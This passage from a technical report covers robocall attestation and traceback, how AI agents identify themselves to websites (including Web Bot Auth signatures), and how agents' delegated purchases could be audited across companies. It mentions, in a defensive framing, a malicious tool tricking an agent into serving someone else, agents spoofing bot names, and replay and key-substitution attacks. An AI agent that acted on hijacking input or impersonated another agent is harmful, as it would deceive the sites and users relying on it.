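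The FCC gives two explanations for wrong attestations, calling vague criteria the "primary cause" and dishonest providers the "main driver". The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a customer's right to a number, so even an honest carrier can attest wrongly. A dishonest carrier has a motive to attest too generously, because its customers want their calls to look trustworthy and it earns more by carrying more calls. In August 2026, the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of those calls.

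### Tracing robocalls back to their source

Phone companies can also trace a suspicious call after it has happened. The Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC has appointed to run this process, asks the company that delivered the call which company handed it over. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it finds the originating carrier and the caller. The method relies on each company's records, so it works even if nobody signed the call.

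The law requires companies to answer these requests. Gateway providers, which bring calls in from abroad, must respond within 24 hours, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The Industry Traceback Group also puts pressure on companies that ignore requests. It now automatically warns the next company along the route, which is still accepting their calls, and since October 2022 it has shown all participating companies which providers repeatedly fail to respond. The group saw unanswered traces decline after these changes.

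The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports that it traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024 and identified 714 providers along their routes. Traces took an average of 4.9 steps, down from 5.9 a year earlier. The number of providers that did not respond fell from 94 to 77. The caller received a warning or lost service in 69% of completed traces, compared with 84% in 2023.

TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises what the group told the FCC about the following year. The originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of traces. A signature can shorten a trace by identifying the signer, but the signer is not always the right company to ask. In about 1,000 traces, a carrier further along the route had applied level A or B, although only the originating carrier may do so. Some signers had not handled the call.

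Fewer than 10% of traces in 2025 ended abroad, compared with about half in 2020. Foreign callers may have moved to US providers, since the group relies on providers' own statements about where they are. On average, at least 30 new providers appeared in traces each month, and some had registered under stolen company identities. A trace can therefore end at a company that has just opened and may soon disappear.

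The number of traces is also tiny compared with the billions of illegal robocalls that Americans receive each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. Even a small number of traces can be useful, though, because one trace can expose the source of a large calling campaign.

### What decides whether a mandate works

A mandate is more likely to succeed when it binds a party that can do the work and would lose something by refusing. French mobile operators and the large US carriers both fit this description. Since 2025, the FCC has required each provider that must sign calls to use its own certificate, where previously it could use another company's. More than 550 providers joined the system that year, up from just over 100 in 2024. The signature now identifies the provider responsible for the attestation, even if a contractor does the signing.

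Enforcement against dishonest providers has been much weaker. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers, which suggests that regulators could stop many illegal calls by removing a few companies. The FCC can remove a provider from its robocall database, which bars other carriers from accepting that provider's calls. Bercu (2025), of the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that this power "gives real teeth to the regime".

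The FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations in December 2024, but only seven providers had lost their authority to sign by the end of 2025. Most of the companies covered by the order had never had that authority, and some of those removed soon registered again. In 2025, the signing system's administrator also suspended 99 providers for unpaid fees and 99 for missing financial data. Nonpayment is easier to prove than knowingly vouching for a false number. The FCC has continued to exclude companies, and *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US numbers.

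A mandate's effect also depends on what it measures. The 2005 IPv6 order counted backbones that could carry IPv6, so agencies could comply without using it. The phone rules have a similar weakness, because they require carriers to sign calls on their IP networks but not to make sure the signatures reach the other end. In May 2026, the FCC proposed to ban carriers from routing calls over TDM when they could use IP. It also proposed that US carriers block unsigned calls they receive directly over IP from other domestic carriers, with exceptions for emergency calls. Blocking every unsigned call would cut off nearly half of all calls. The narrower rule targets calls that should already be signed, but the FCC acknowledges that dishonest carriers might respond by moving entirely to TDM.

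Exemptions can protect small companies while a standard is new, but companies may keep claiming them long after the reason has gone. The FCC still exempts providers that can't obtain permission to sign calls. Its staff reviewed the 338 database filings that claimed this exemption and found that 272 gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption and 57 gave an inadequate reason. The other nine came from relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which the FCC is considering separately. The FCC now proposes to end the exemption. It can't end the exemption for TDM networks, which affects far more calls, because Congress wrote that one into the Act.

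Even perfect compliance achieves little if the credential doesn't certify what people need to know. A correct A-level attestation shows that a caller may use a number, not that the caller is honest, so a fraudster who rents a number legally can qualify for one. The FCC (2025) conceded that, for people who answer the phone, call authentication "often does not let them know who is calling". It proposed that when a carrier tells a customer's phone that a call has level A, it must also send the caller's verified name. That would give people useful information, but it would depend on the same originating carriers to check the name.

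## How agents identify themselves to websites

When an agent sends a request to a website, the site's operator knows only the address it came from and the text that the agent's software put in it, whereas a phone company that receives a call knows which carrier handed it over.

### Names, addresses and shared secrets

Web requests normally carry a line called User-Agent, in which the software names itself. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, that line can contain the name ChatGPT-User, but any other program can send the same name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even honest agents can have trouble with this line. An agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, although its operator also wants sites to recognise the agent.

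DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* describes a test in which the company, which sells bot detection, sent 698,214 sites a request that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. Of those sites, 79.7% let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the addresses that the real ChatGPT-User uses, so the sites could have detected the false claim. The test doesn't show how many sites were fooled, because a site that lets everyone in would have accepted the request under any name, and a site that blocks ChatGPT would have stopped the real one too. DataDome's better evidence of harm is a surge of apparent visitors from ChatGPT that turned out to be scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. They made 22 requests a second, and one opened 109 product pages in five seconds.

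Checking the sender's address is more reliable, because a program can't easily receive replies at an address it doesn't control. An operator can publish a list of its agent's addresses, and a site can then reject requests that use the agent's name but come from elsewhere. But many operators rent servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may later assign them to another customer. Buying a block of addresses takes money and expertise, and the block may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. Some operators also publish incomplete lists. If the agent runs on the user's computer, it has the user's address, which hundreds of the internet provider's other customers may share through carrier-grade NAT.

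Some sites check an agent's identity with reverse DNS, which looks up the name registered for an IP address. If the name is bot7.agent.example, the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. An impostor can register any name for its own address, but it can't make agent.example's records point there. This works well for a company that controls the records for its addresses, but an operator on rented servers often doesn't control them.

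An operator can avoid relying on addresses by agreeing on a secret, often called an API key, with each site and sending it with every request. This is practical for a few partners, but an agent that might visit any site would need a separate secret for each one, because a site that held a common secret could use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere.

### Agents that look like ordinary visitors

These methods all assume that the operator wants sites to recognise its agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that some agents will act inside the customer's own browser or app. Such an agent may look to the site like an ordinary logged-in customer.

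Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs its browser on a cloud server. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of the Muse requests DataDome sampled came from cloud and delivery networks, so a site could guess that they were automated but not whose agent sent them. Site owners can allow or block the bots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon by name, but those settings miss an agent that uses a regular browser and gives no bot name. About 9% of the sampled requests went to sensitive pages, mostly forms but also logins and payments, where a site has more reason to care who sent them.

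The latest edition of the AI Agent Index shows how few agents gave sites a reliable way to recognise them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025:

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The operator publishes a stable User-Agent name and address ranges | 7 |
| The agent uses a name like Chrome's and a home or local address | 6 |
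| The agent signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

The rows come from separate questions, so they don't add up to 30. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves in ways their documentation doesn't cover. Thirteen of the 30 automate business tasks and may have less need to identify themselves to outside websites. The Index also gives every product equal weight. It predates Muse, which soon sent more requests than any other agent to the sites that HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, monitors.

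### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth lets a site check an agent's identity without relying on its network address. Meunier, who works for Cloudflare, and Major, who works for Google, describe it in their draft. In the flight example, it works as follows:

1. The agent operator generates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed location on its website, in a file called a key directory.
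2. The agent prepares a request for fares from the airline's site.
3. The agent's software selects the parts of the request to protect, writes them out in a standard form, and signs that text with the private key.
4. It adds three headers to the request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the operator's keys.
5. The airline's server reads that address and fetches the key directory over HTTPS, unless it already has a recent copy.
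6. The server writes out the same parts of the request it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches them.

A content delivery network in front of the airline's site can do the last two steps on the site's behalf, using the same stored copy of the keys for many sites.

This is the draft's example request, with the names changed to fit the flight booking:

```
GET /fares HTTP/1.1
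Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1700000000;
                 expires=1700011111;
                 keyid="ba3e64==";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=abc==
```

The first two lines belong to any web request. The rest have these meanings:

| Part | Meaning |
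|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The website where the operator publishes its keys |
| "@authority" | The signature covers the name of the receiving site, airline.example |
| "signature-agent";key="sig1" | The signature also covers the operator's address, so nobody can swap in another |
| created, expires | The signature's start and end times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970; here they are about three hours apart |
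| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, which the site uses to pick the right key from the directory |
| tag | A label that separates these signatures from those made for other purposes |
| Signature | The signature itself, replaced here by a short placeholder |

The three headers share the label sig1 because a request can carry more than one signature. For example, an agent might use a browser that another company runs on its own servers. The agent and the browser company can both sign, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The airline then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. Showing that the agent authorised the browser to act for it requires a separate standard for delegation.

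Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is verified if its signature and key are valid, and invalid if either one isn't or if the signature has expired. If the site can't obtain the key, perhaps because the operator's server is down, the request is unverified, and the site should rely on its other checks.

Fetching keys creates a risk for the site, because whoever sends the request chooses the address they are fetched from. An attacker could trick the airline's server into contacting a machine inside the airline's private network by giving that machine's address. Sites should refuse to fetch from private addresses and limit the size and duration of each download.

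### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

HTTPS lets the airline verify that the key came from agent.example, but that helps little if the airline has never heard of agent.example. Google's agents sign as agent.bot.goog, and a site owner can learn from Google's documentation that the name is Google's. But a fraudster can register a plausible domain name, get a free certificate and publish keys at that domain, much as spammers authenticate mail from newly registered domains.

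An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them on later visits. An airline can use the protocol to give a well-behaved agent easier access, but blocking a badly behaved one may work only until its operator registers another name. Lists of approved agents would help, though they give whoever keeps them power over everyone else.

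Meunier and Major also require sites to look up each key by both its fingerprint and the address where it was published. Suppose the airline used the fingerprint alone. An attacker could publish a key at evil.example and send a signed request, which would lead the airline to fetch and store the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but give agent.example as its address. The airline would find the fingerprint in its store, confirm the signature and credit the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example couldn't detect this, because the airline would never have fetched its directory, and changing its keys wouldn't help.

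Even a correct signature normally identifies an agent service, not the person using it. If one user of a popular agent tries stolen card numbers on the airline's site, blocking the service's address would also lock out all its other users, as with an address behind carrier-grade NAT. Cloudflare has added an identifier called a Hashed User ID. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes it as a way for sites to act on a single account behind a shared agent.

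### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who gets a copy of a signed request may be able to reuse its signature in a replay attack. The signature in the example covers the airline's name, so it won't work at another airline. But it doesn't cover the page, the type of request or its contents. For about three hours, someone who copied the fare search could use the same three headers to send the airline a different request, such as a booking. HTTPS stops outsiders from reading the headers in transit, but the headers might leak from a server's logs or from a company that handles the traffic in between.

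An agent can reduce the danger by signing more of the request. If the signature includes the page's path, it works only for that page. To protect the contents of a form, the agent must add a digest, a short code computed from those contents, and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a digest would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise send as they produce it. An agent can therefore follow the draft and still leave its bookings open to tampering by anyone who handles them after HTTPS decryption.

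An operator can also make signatures expire sooner. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about one minute because it doesn't check whether a request repeats a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. To reject repeats, a site has to store every recent nonce and share that record among all the servers that might receive a copy of the request, which is a lot of work for a network with servers around the world.

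Changing keys is easy. The operator publishes a new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one. Sites still recognise the agent because they identify it by its address, which hasn't changed.

The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies. In the draft's sample directory, copies stay valid for one day. If a thief steals a key just after the airline has fetched it, the airline might accept the thief's signatures for almost a day, even if the operator removes the key at once. The operator could ask sites to refresh more often, but that would increase traffic and the chance that a short outage leaves sites without a usable key.

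### From proposal to working-group draft

Web Bot Auth builds on a general standard for signing web messages that the IETF published in February 2024. Rijo reports that Cloudflare proposed the protocol on 15 May 2025 and added signatures to its Verified Bots programme on 1 July. On the same day, Cloudflare opened a trial that let sites charge crawlers for access, which requires identifying the crawler to bill.

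The IETF approved a charter for the working group on 23 October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. By then, Cloudflare had been using the protocol for 14 months. By contrast, the IPv6 standard was published years before most networks had any use for it. Deploying the agent protocol before it was standardized gave the engineers experience with real traffic, but it also meant that companies deployed versions the group was still changing. The protocol is not yet a Proposed Standard and can still change.

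### Who signs and who checks

In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category called signed agents for services that act on instructions from individual users. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four outside members as ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two companies that run browsers for other people's agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. To join, an operator has to sign its requests, accept Cloudflare's policy and submit a form. Meunier and Major designed the signing protocol to work even if the agent and the site have had no earlier contact, but Cloudflare treats an agent as verified only after its operator has registered.

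Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that other companies use to run agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service. This helps a site recognise Amazon's service but not the company whose agent is using it. Amazon plans to offer separate keys for its customers.

In May 2026, Google documented that some of its agents sign their requests. Meta seems to have started doing the same around mid-October, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on some requests from Muse and from Meta-WebIndexer, a crawler that collects pages for search. Segura described the number as "relatively small" and gave no percentage.

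Several companies that protect websites can check the signatures. Cloudflare does so across its network, DataDome has added support for Meta's signatures, and Akamai, another large delivery network, describes the same method. A site that uses one of these services may therefore need little new software. Site owners still have to decide what to do with the result, and nobody has published a count of how many owners act on it.

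There is also no direct measurement of the share of agent requests that carry a signature. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security's figures for October 2026, which allow a rough estimate. On the sites HUMAN protects, Muse sent 59% of agent requests and ChatGPT Agent sent 15.9%. If ChatGPT Agent still signs all its requests, as the AI Agent Index found it did, at least about 16% of agent requests on those sites carry a signature. If Meta signed all requests from Muse, the share would rise to about 75%. The estimate leaves out any signatures from smaller agents and from OpenAI's other browsing products, which sent another 14% of requests.

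Those figures cover only agents, and crawlers make far more requests. DataDome counted 12.4 billion requests from two Meta crawlers in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 58.2 million in September from all agentic browsers, including Muse. The share of all AI traffic that carries a signature therefore depends mostly on whether operators sign their crawlers' requests.

### Early signs of inertia

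Web Bot Auth already has a small installed base. In early versions, the Signature-Agent header contained only the operator's address. The engineers later added a label, such as sig1, so that a request could carry several signatures without confusion. The current draft requires agents to send the new form, but some still send the old one, and the draft lets sites accept it. This is sensible, because a site that rejected the old form would turn away honest agents. But it also gives operators with working software little reason to update it, so sites may have to support both forms for years.

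The older methods are much more widely used. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to continue using IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent names, because Google signs only some of its agents' requests. Google calls address and User-Agent checks the "de facto standard", with decades of systems and policies built around them. It published address ranges for its agents when it introduced the name they use, Google-Agent, on 20 March 2026. Instructions for checking signatures followed on 4 May, according to Google's *Changelog*. Meta's public documentation still described only address checks at the end of October.

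Google's caution is practical, because the protocol may still change and a site that relied on signatures alone would reject genuine Google requests that lacked one. But as long as many requests arrive unsigned, a site can't retire its address lists, so checking signatures adds work without removing any. Early adopters of IPv6 had the same problem with dual stack. Web Bot Auth is much easier to run alongside address lists than IPv6 was to run alongside IPv4, especially if a delivery network checks the signatures.

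DataDome still has to recognise most of Muse's requests by fingerprinting, which means examining small technical details of the visitor's browser. Segura wrote that this remains necessary because Meta signs so few requests. A site that can already recognise Muse by fingerprinting gains less from a signature, which relieves some of the pressure to sign. But fingerprinting is less dependable than a signature, because an agent's operator can change the browser and an impostor can imitate it.

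Signing requests may be harder for agents that run on users' own devices. A cloud service can keep its private key on servers it controls, but if the operator of a browser extension put the same key in every copy, anyone who installed the extension could try to extract it. The operator could instead give each copy its own key or sign requests on a central server. Both add work, and separate keys could also make users easier to track. One browser extension, OpenAI's Codex for Chrome, sent 5.2% of agent requests in HUMAN's October figures.

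Partial signing also makes it easy for a program to pose as Google-Agent. The program can leave out the signature, and a site that checks only the User-Agent name will still let it in. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, and the draft has no mechanism like HSTS or DMARC for an operator to announce that it signs every request.

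## Tracing an agent's action across organisations

Web Bot Auth lets an airline check which operator signed a request. It doesn't help a customer find out what went wrong in a purchase that involved several companies' software. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had passed the task to a booking agency's agent, which dealt with the airline's agent. Unless the three agents' records can be linked, the user can't tell which agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

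### One purchase, four companies

Suppose that the user's agent hands the Lisbon–Oslo booking to an agent at a travel agency. That second agent buys the ticket from the airline and pays through a payment service. Each step needs its own record, and different standards apply:

| Step | What the record must show | Standards that help |
|---|---|---|
| The user instructs the agent | The request, the €300 limit and the time | OAuth for the permission; no agreed format for the instruction |
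| The agent hands the booking to the agency's agent | Who passed what authority to whom | A2A for the message; OAuth for one step of delegation |
| The agency's agent calls the airline | Which software called, for whom, and what it bought | MCP for the message; SPIFFE and WIMSE for the software's identity |
| The agency's agent pays | The amount, the payee and the user's consent | Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol |

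OAuth gives a program limited access to an account without revealing the user's password. If the user has an account at the travel agency, they log in at the agency's authorization server and approve the agent's request. The server then issues a token that lists the permitted actions and an expiry time, and the agency's other systems accept the token until it expires. The permissions are often as broad as "make bookings". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express narrower ones, such as booking a single ticket for up to €300. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, an article on agents' permissions, points out that even a precise token offers little protection if a malicious tool has tricked the agent into serving someone else.

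The two agents can exchange messages over Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it, but the agent's own operator writes the description.

The agency's agent might reach the airline's booking system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI models call outside tools. MCP now has authorization rules based on OAuth, but authorization is optional for servers. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none of them had authentication. The scan can't represent servers on companies' private networks, and some of the exposed servers may have offered nothing worth protecting.

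SPIFFE is a standard for identifying running software. A company's identity server checks where a program is running, then issues it a short-lived certificate with a name such as "booking agent at travel.example". The certificate can distinguish one running copy from thousands of others. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and the IETF's WIMSE group is developing similar identities that also work between different systems. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as the only production-ready standards among those it assessed. It adds that the certificate identifies a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

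For the payment, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent will buy on its own, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part. If the intent mandate set a €300 limit, the payment service would have grounds to refuse a €420 charge, and the user would have evidence in a dispute.

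A mandate can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, notes that an agent can produce a valid signature after the person behind it has lost the authority to spend. The details of a transaction can also change after someone approves it. ChainIT's design ties each approval to a digest of the exact transaction, including the payee and amount, and issues a credential that works only once. ChainIT sells products based on this design, but the problem also affects human employees. For example, a finance director may approve a payment under a delegation that their employer has since changed.

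### Where the chain breaks

OAuth handles the first step of delegation well, but difficulties start when the agency's agent passes part of the task to another program. The agent can ask an authorization server to exchange its token for a new one. The token-exchange standard lets the server list earlier actors in the new token, so Prakash's objection that the new token carries no record of the original chain is too strong. Kühlewind and Birkholz plan to use that list. But the list is optional, and the standard doesn't let a service consider earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Someone who investigates later can read the earlier names only if the server included them.

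Only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's permissions. If the agency's agent wants to give a helper program a smaller budget, it has to go back to the server, which may belong to another company.

A second break occurs where companies have no authority that they all trust. Suppose the airline receives a token from the agent operator's server stating that the user has agreed to spend €300. The airline can check the signature, but it has no particular reason to trust that server's information about the user. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, treats this as the normal case, since two companies whose agents interact usually have no earlier agreement covering it. Browsers solved a similar problem for HTTPS by shipping a list of certificate authorities, but those authorities vouch for domain names. Nobody has a comparable list of authorities that can vouch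 for what a user has allowed an agent to do.

Many websites have no interface for agents, so the agency's agent may have to log in to the airline's ordinary website with a password. The site then recognises it by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each request. The cookie shows which account logged in, but not whether an agent was using it, who sent the agent or what limits the agent had. When Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed their work to the WIMSE group in May 2026, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie, an API key or some other login method outside OAuth.

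Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. If five agents use the same key, the receiving service can't tell from its log which one made a request, much as it can't tell from an IP address which customer behind a carrier-grade NAT made one.

The survey identifies five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

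- checking whether an agent's actions match what the user meant
- accountability when agents delegate repeatedly
- the integrity of an agent's identity
- opaque governance and weak enforcement
- keeping identity systems sustainable to operate

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. They are persuasive about the first gap, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input, so no credential can certify what it will do next. Repeated delegation looks more like an ordinary engineering problem, and Prakash has built a working solution to part of it.

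The US standards institute NIST has been slower to offer anything a company could implement. By April 2026 it had published a concept paper that named five areas of work but contained no implementation guidance, according to Otsuka and colleagues. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in a blog series, presented NIST's design principles. These principles can guide later standards, but two companies that follow them may still build systems that can't read each other's tokens.

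### Tokens that can only narrow authority

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses a token that grows as agents pass it along. For the flight, it could work like this:

1. The user, or a system acting for the user, signs the first block. It allows the agent to search for and book flights, with a budget of €300, at most two further delegations and an expiry time of 18:00.
2. The agent adds a block for the agency's agent and signs it with its own key. This block allows one booking from Lisbon to Oslo, for up to €300, before 17:00, and states the purpose.
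3. The agency's agent presents the token to the airline, which checks all the signatures and limits.
4. After the purchase, the agency's agent can add a completion block with the cost and a digest of the result.

Each block may reduce the authority in the block before it but can't increase it. If S is the set of permitted actions and b the budget, a valid token satisfies S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ and b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ b₂. If the agency's agent adds a block with a budget of €420, the check fails. The agent can narrow the token without contacting the server that issued it, and the airline can check the result using public keys. Macaroons, an older design, require the service that checks a token to have the secret that created it, so that service could also forge one.

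AIP gives long-lived agents a name under their operator's web domain. A temporary agent can use its public key as its name, so nobody has to register it for a task that may last a few seconds.

In Prakash's tests, checking a simple token for a single step took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. Each delegation added 340–380 bytes to the token, so five add less than 2 kilobytes, and checking a token of that length still took under a millisecond. In a trial with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of the roughly 2.7 seconds the task took, or 0.086%.

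Prakash also tried 600 attacks in six categories, and the software rejected all of them. In two categories, delegating more times than allowed and evading the audit record, only the multi-step token caught the attacks. Since Prakash both designed the protocol and chose the attacks, these results mainly show that the software enforces its own rules. The speed figures are more informative, because they make it hard for a company to reject such tokens as too slow.

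Narrowing a token doesn't fully enforce a budget. The agency's agent could present the same €300 token to two airlines at the same time. Each would find it valid, and together they could charge €600. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total and reserve the money before each purchase, as Blackburn and colleagues propose. The airlines then depend on a shared service again, which the token was partly meant to avoid.

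AIP also needs the airline to take part. An airline that does not support AIP will ignore the token and sell the ticket at whatever price the agent accepts.

### The AUDIT proposal

AIP controls authority before a purchase. AUDIT, the IETF proposal for holding agents to account, is meant for afterwards, when someone wants to prove what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant record its own part and that all the records carry the same trace number. Each record also points to the event that led to it. For the flight, the trail might look like this:

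| Record | Kept by | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interaction | Agent operator, for the user | – | The user asks for a flight under €300 |
| 2. Delegation | Agent operator | 1 | The agency's agent may spend up to €300 |
| 3. Action | Airline | 2 | The airline sells a ticket for €420 |
| 4. Action | Payment service | 3 | The payment service charges €420 |

These records suggest that the agency's agent overspent. If record 2 had allowed €500, the user's agent would have made the mistake. The draft has a fourth type of record for changes in authority, so the trail could also show if the user had agreed to a higher limit halfway through. An ordinary payment log would contain only the last line.

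An agent that keeps its own records could alter them, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service that is independent of the agent. Attestation can strengthen a record by providing evidence of which software produced it, and in what configuration. A transparency log can also strengthen a record, because the log's operator can add entries but can't change or remove them, so a company can't later deny that a record existed. The airline also records the request it actually received, which provides a check on the agent's record.

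The architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to take part. A trace number that travels with a request can reveal the size of the task and which companies handled it earlier, and a travel agency may not want an airline to know that. The draft suggests replacing those details with an opaque reference at the company's boundary. An investigator would then need the agency's help to follow the trail across that boundary.

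Much of AUDIT relies on standards that other groups are still writing. The draft lists six areas that would need new specifications, including the record format and the way to pass the trace number along. In Guérin's study, the need to change other protocols also counted against IPv6. Thomas Fossati raised an early objection about coordination in the May 2026 discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, remarking that the work seemed to overlap a lot with WIMSE, OAuth and other groups.

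Kühlewind, backed by engineers at Ericsson, Microsoft and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, had asked the IETF for a session at its July meeting that could lead directly to a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July and gave no reason in its public history of the request. The reason probably wasn't a lack of interest in agents, since three of the five exploratory sessions the IETF held that month were about them, including one on agent communication protocols and another on ways to discover agents.

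AUDIT got a session in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda reserved 30 of its 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. A session can't create a working group by itself, because the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter first. Flanagan, writing after the meeting, suspected that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to send through them, would be at least as hard as developing them.

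### IPv6 addresses as agent identifiers

A simpler idea is to give each agent a unique, traceable IPv6 address, which sites would record in their ordinary logs. A standard IPv6 subnet, the block that a single local network uses, has 2⁶⁴ addresses, or about 18 billion billion, so an operator could use a new one for every task. An investigator wouldn't need the port number and exact time that are needed to tell apart hundreds of agents sharing one IPv4 address.

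An IP address identifies a point where something connects to the network, not whoever is acting there. An agent's address normally changes when its operator switches cloud providers, and two agents on one server can share an address. Operators could keep a register of which agent used which address at which time, but investigators would then have to rely on operators to keep it honestly.

An address also identifies only the sender at one step. In the flight purchase, the airline sees the address of the travel agency's agent, but not that of the agent that gave it the task. Neither address shows who authorised the purchase or set the €300 limit. A signed delegation record can show both, over IPv4 or IPv6.

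The proposal would also depend on the move to IPv6, which is far from complete. An agent with only an IPv6 address would reach the 58% of popular websites without IPv6 through a translator. Those sites would log the translator's shared IPv4 address instead of the agent's own, so tracing the agent would again require the translator's logs. IPv6 addresses could still serve as supporting evidence where both the agent and the site have them.

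### One missing participant

Two companies can benefit from signed requests on their own, but a complete audit trail for the flight needs four companies to keep compatible records and pass on the trace number. If each company independently had a 70% chance of doing this, a given pair would both do it 49% of the time, but all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Most of BGPsec's benefit likewise requires every network on a route to take part.

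It also matters which company is missing from the trail. If the payment service keeps no compatible record, the other three companies can still show who agreed to the price. But the agency is between the agent operator and the airline, so if its agent drops the trace number, nothing connects the operator's record of a request to the airline's record of a sale.

An operator whose agents often overspend has more to lose from accurate records than a careful one, so the records most likely to be missing are those that would show who was at fault. Fraudulent callers have a similar motive for routing calls over old phone links, which strips the signatures.

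Tracing is sometimes still possible when the automatic trail has a gap. As with robocall tracebacks, an investigator could question one company after another, asking the airline who bought the ticket and then asking the travel agency who ordered it. Phone companies have to answer such questions by law, but agent operators have no general duty to do so. As of April 2026, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

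Purchases are probably the easiest case for this slower method, because the companies need invoices and payment records anyway. But if an agent sends a customer's home address to a delivery company that didn't need it, no money changes hands, and the companies may keep no record of why the agent sent it.

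## Privacy and control over who is admitted

The records that help an investigator trace a purchase can also help others profile the customer, so some critics object to naming every agent. Others worry more about which company keeps the list of acceptable names, because small agent operators might need its approval to use much of the web.

### What an identifier can reveal

Suppose a person's agent gives the identifier 7F3A to every site it visits. On Monday it searches for wheelchair-accessible flats, on Tuesday it applies for a job, and on Wednesday it asks a bank about retiring early. None of the three sites learns much by itself. But a company that obtained all three logs could match them by the identifier, and if the employer's log contained the person's name, the company could link that name to the flat search and the bank enquiry.

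Flanagan is particularly concerned about this kind of correlation. Data brokers have long collected what people do on the web, but an agent's requests may also reveal what its user wanted, what limits they set and which decisions they left to the agent. She adds that some reasons for identifying agents don't require an identity. For example, a site that wants to offer agents a simpler version of its pages only needs to know that the visitor is an agent.

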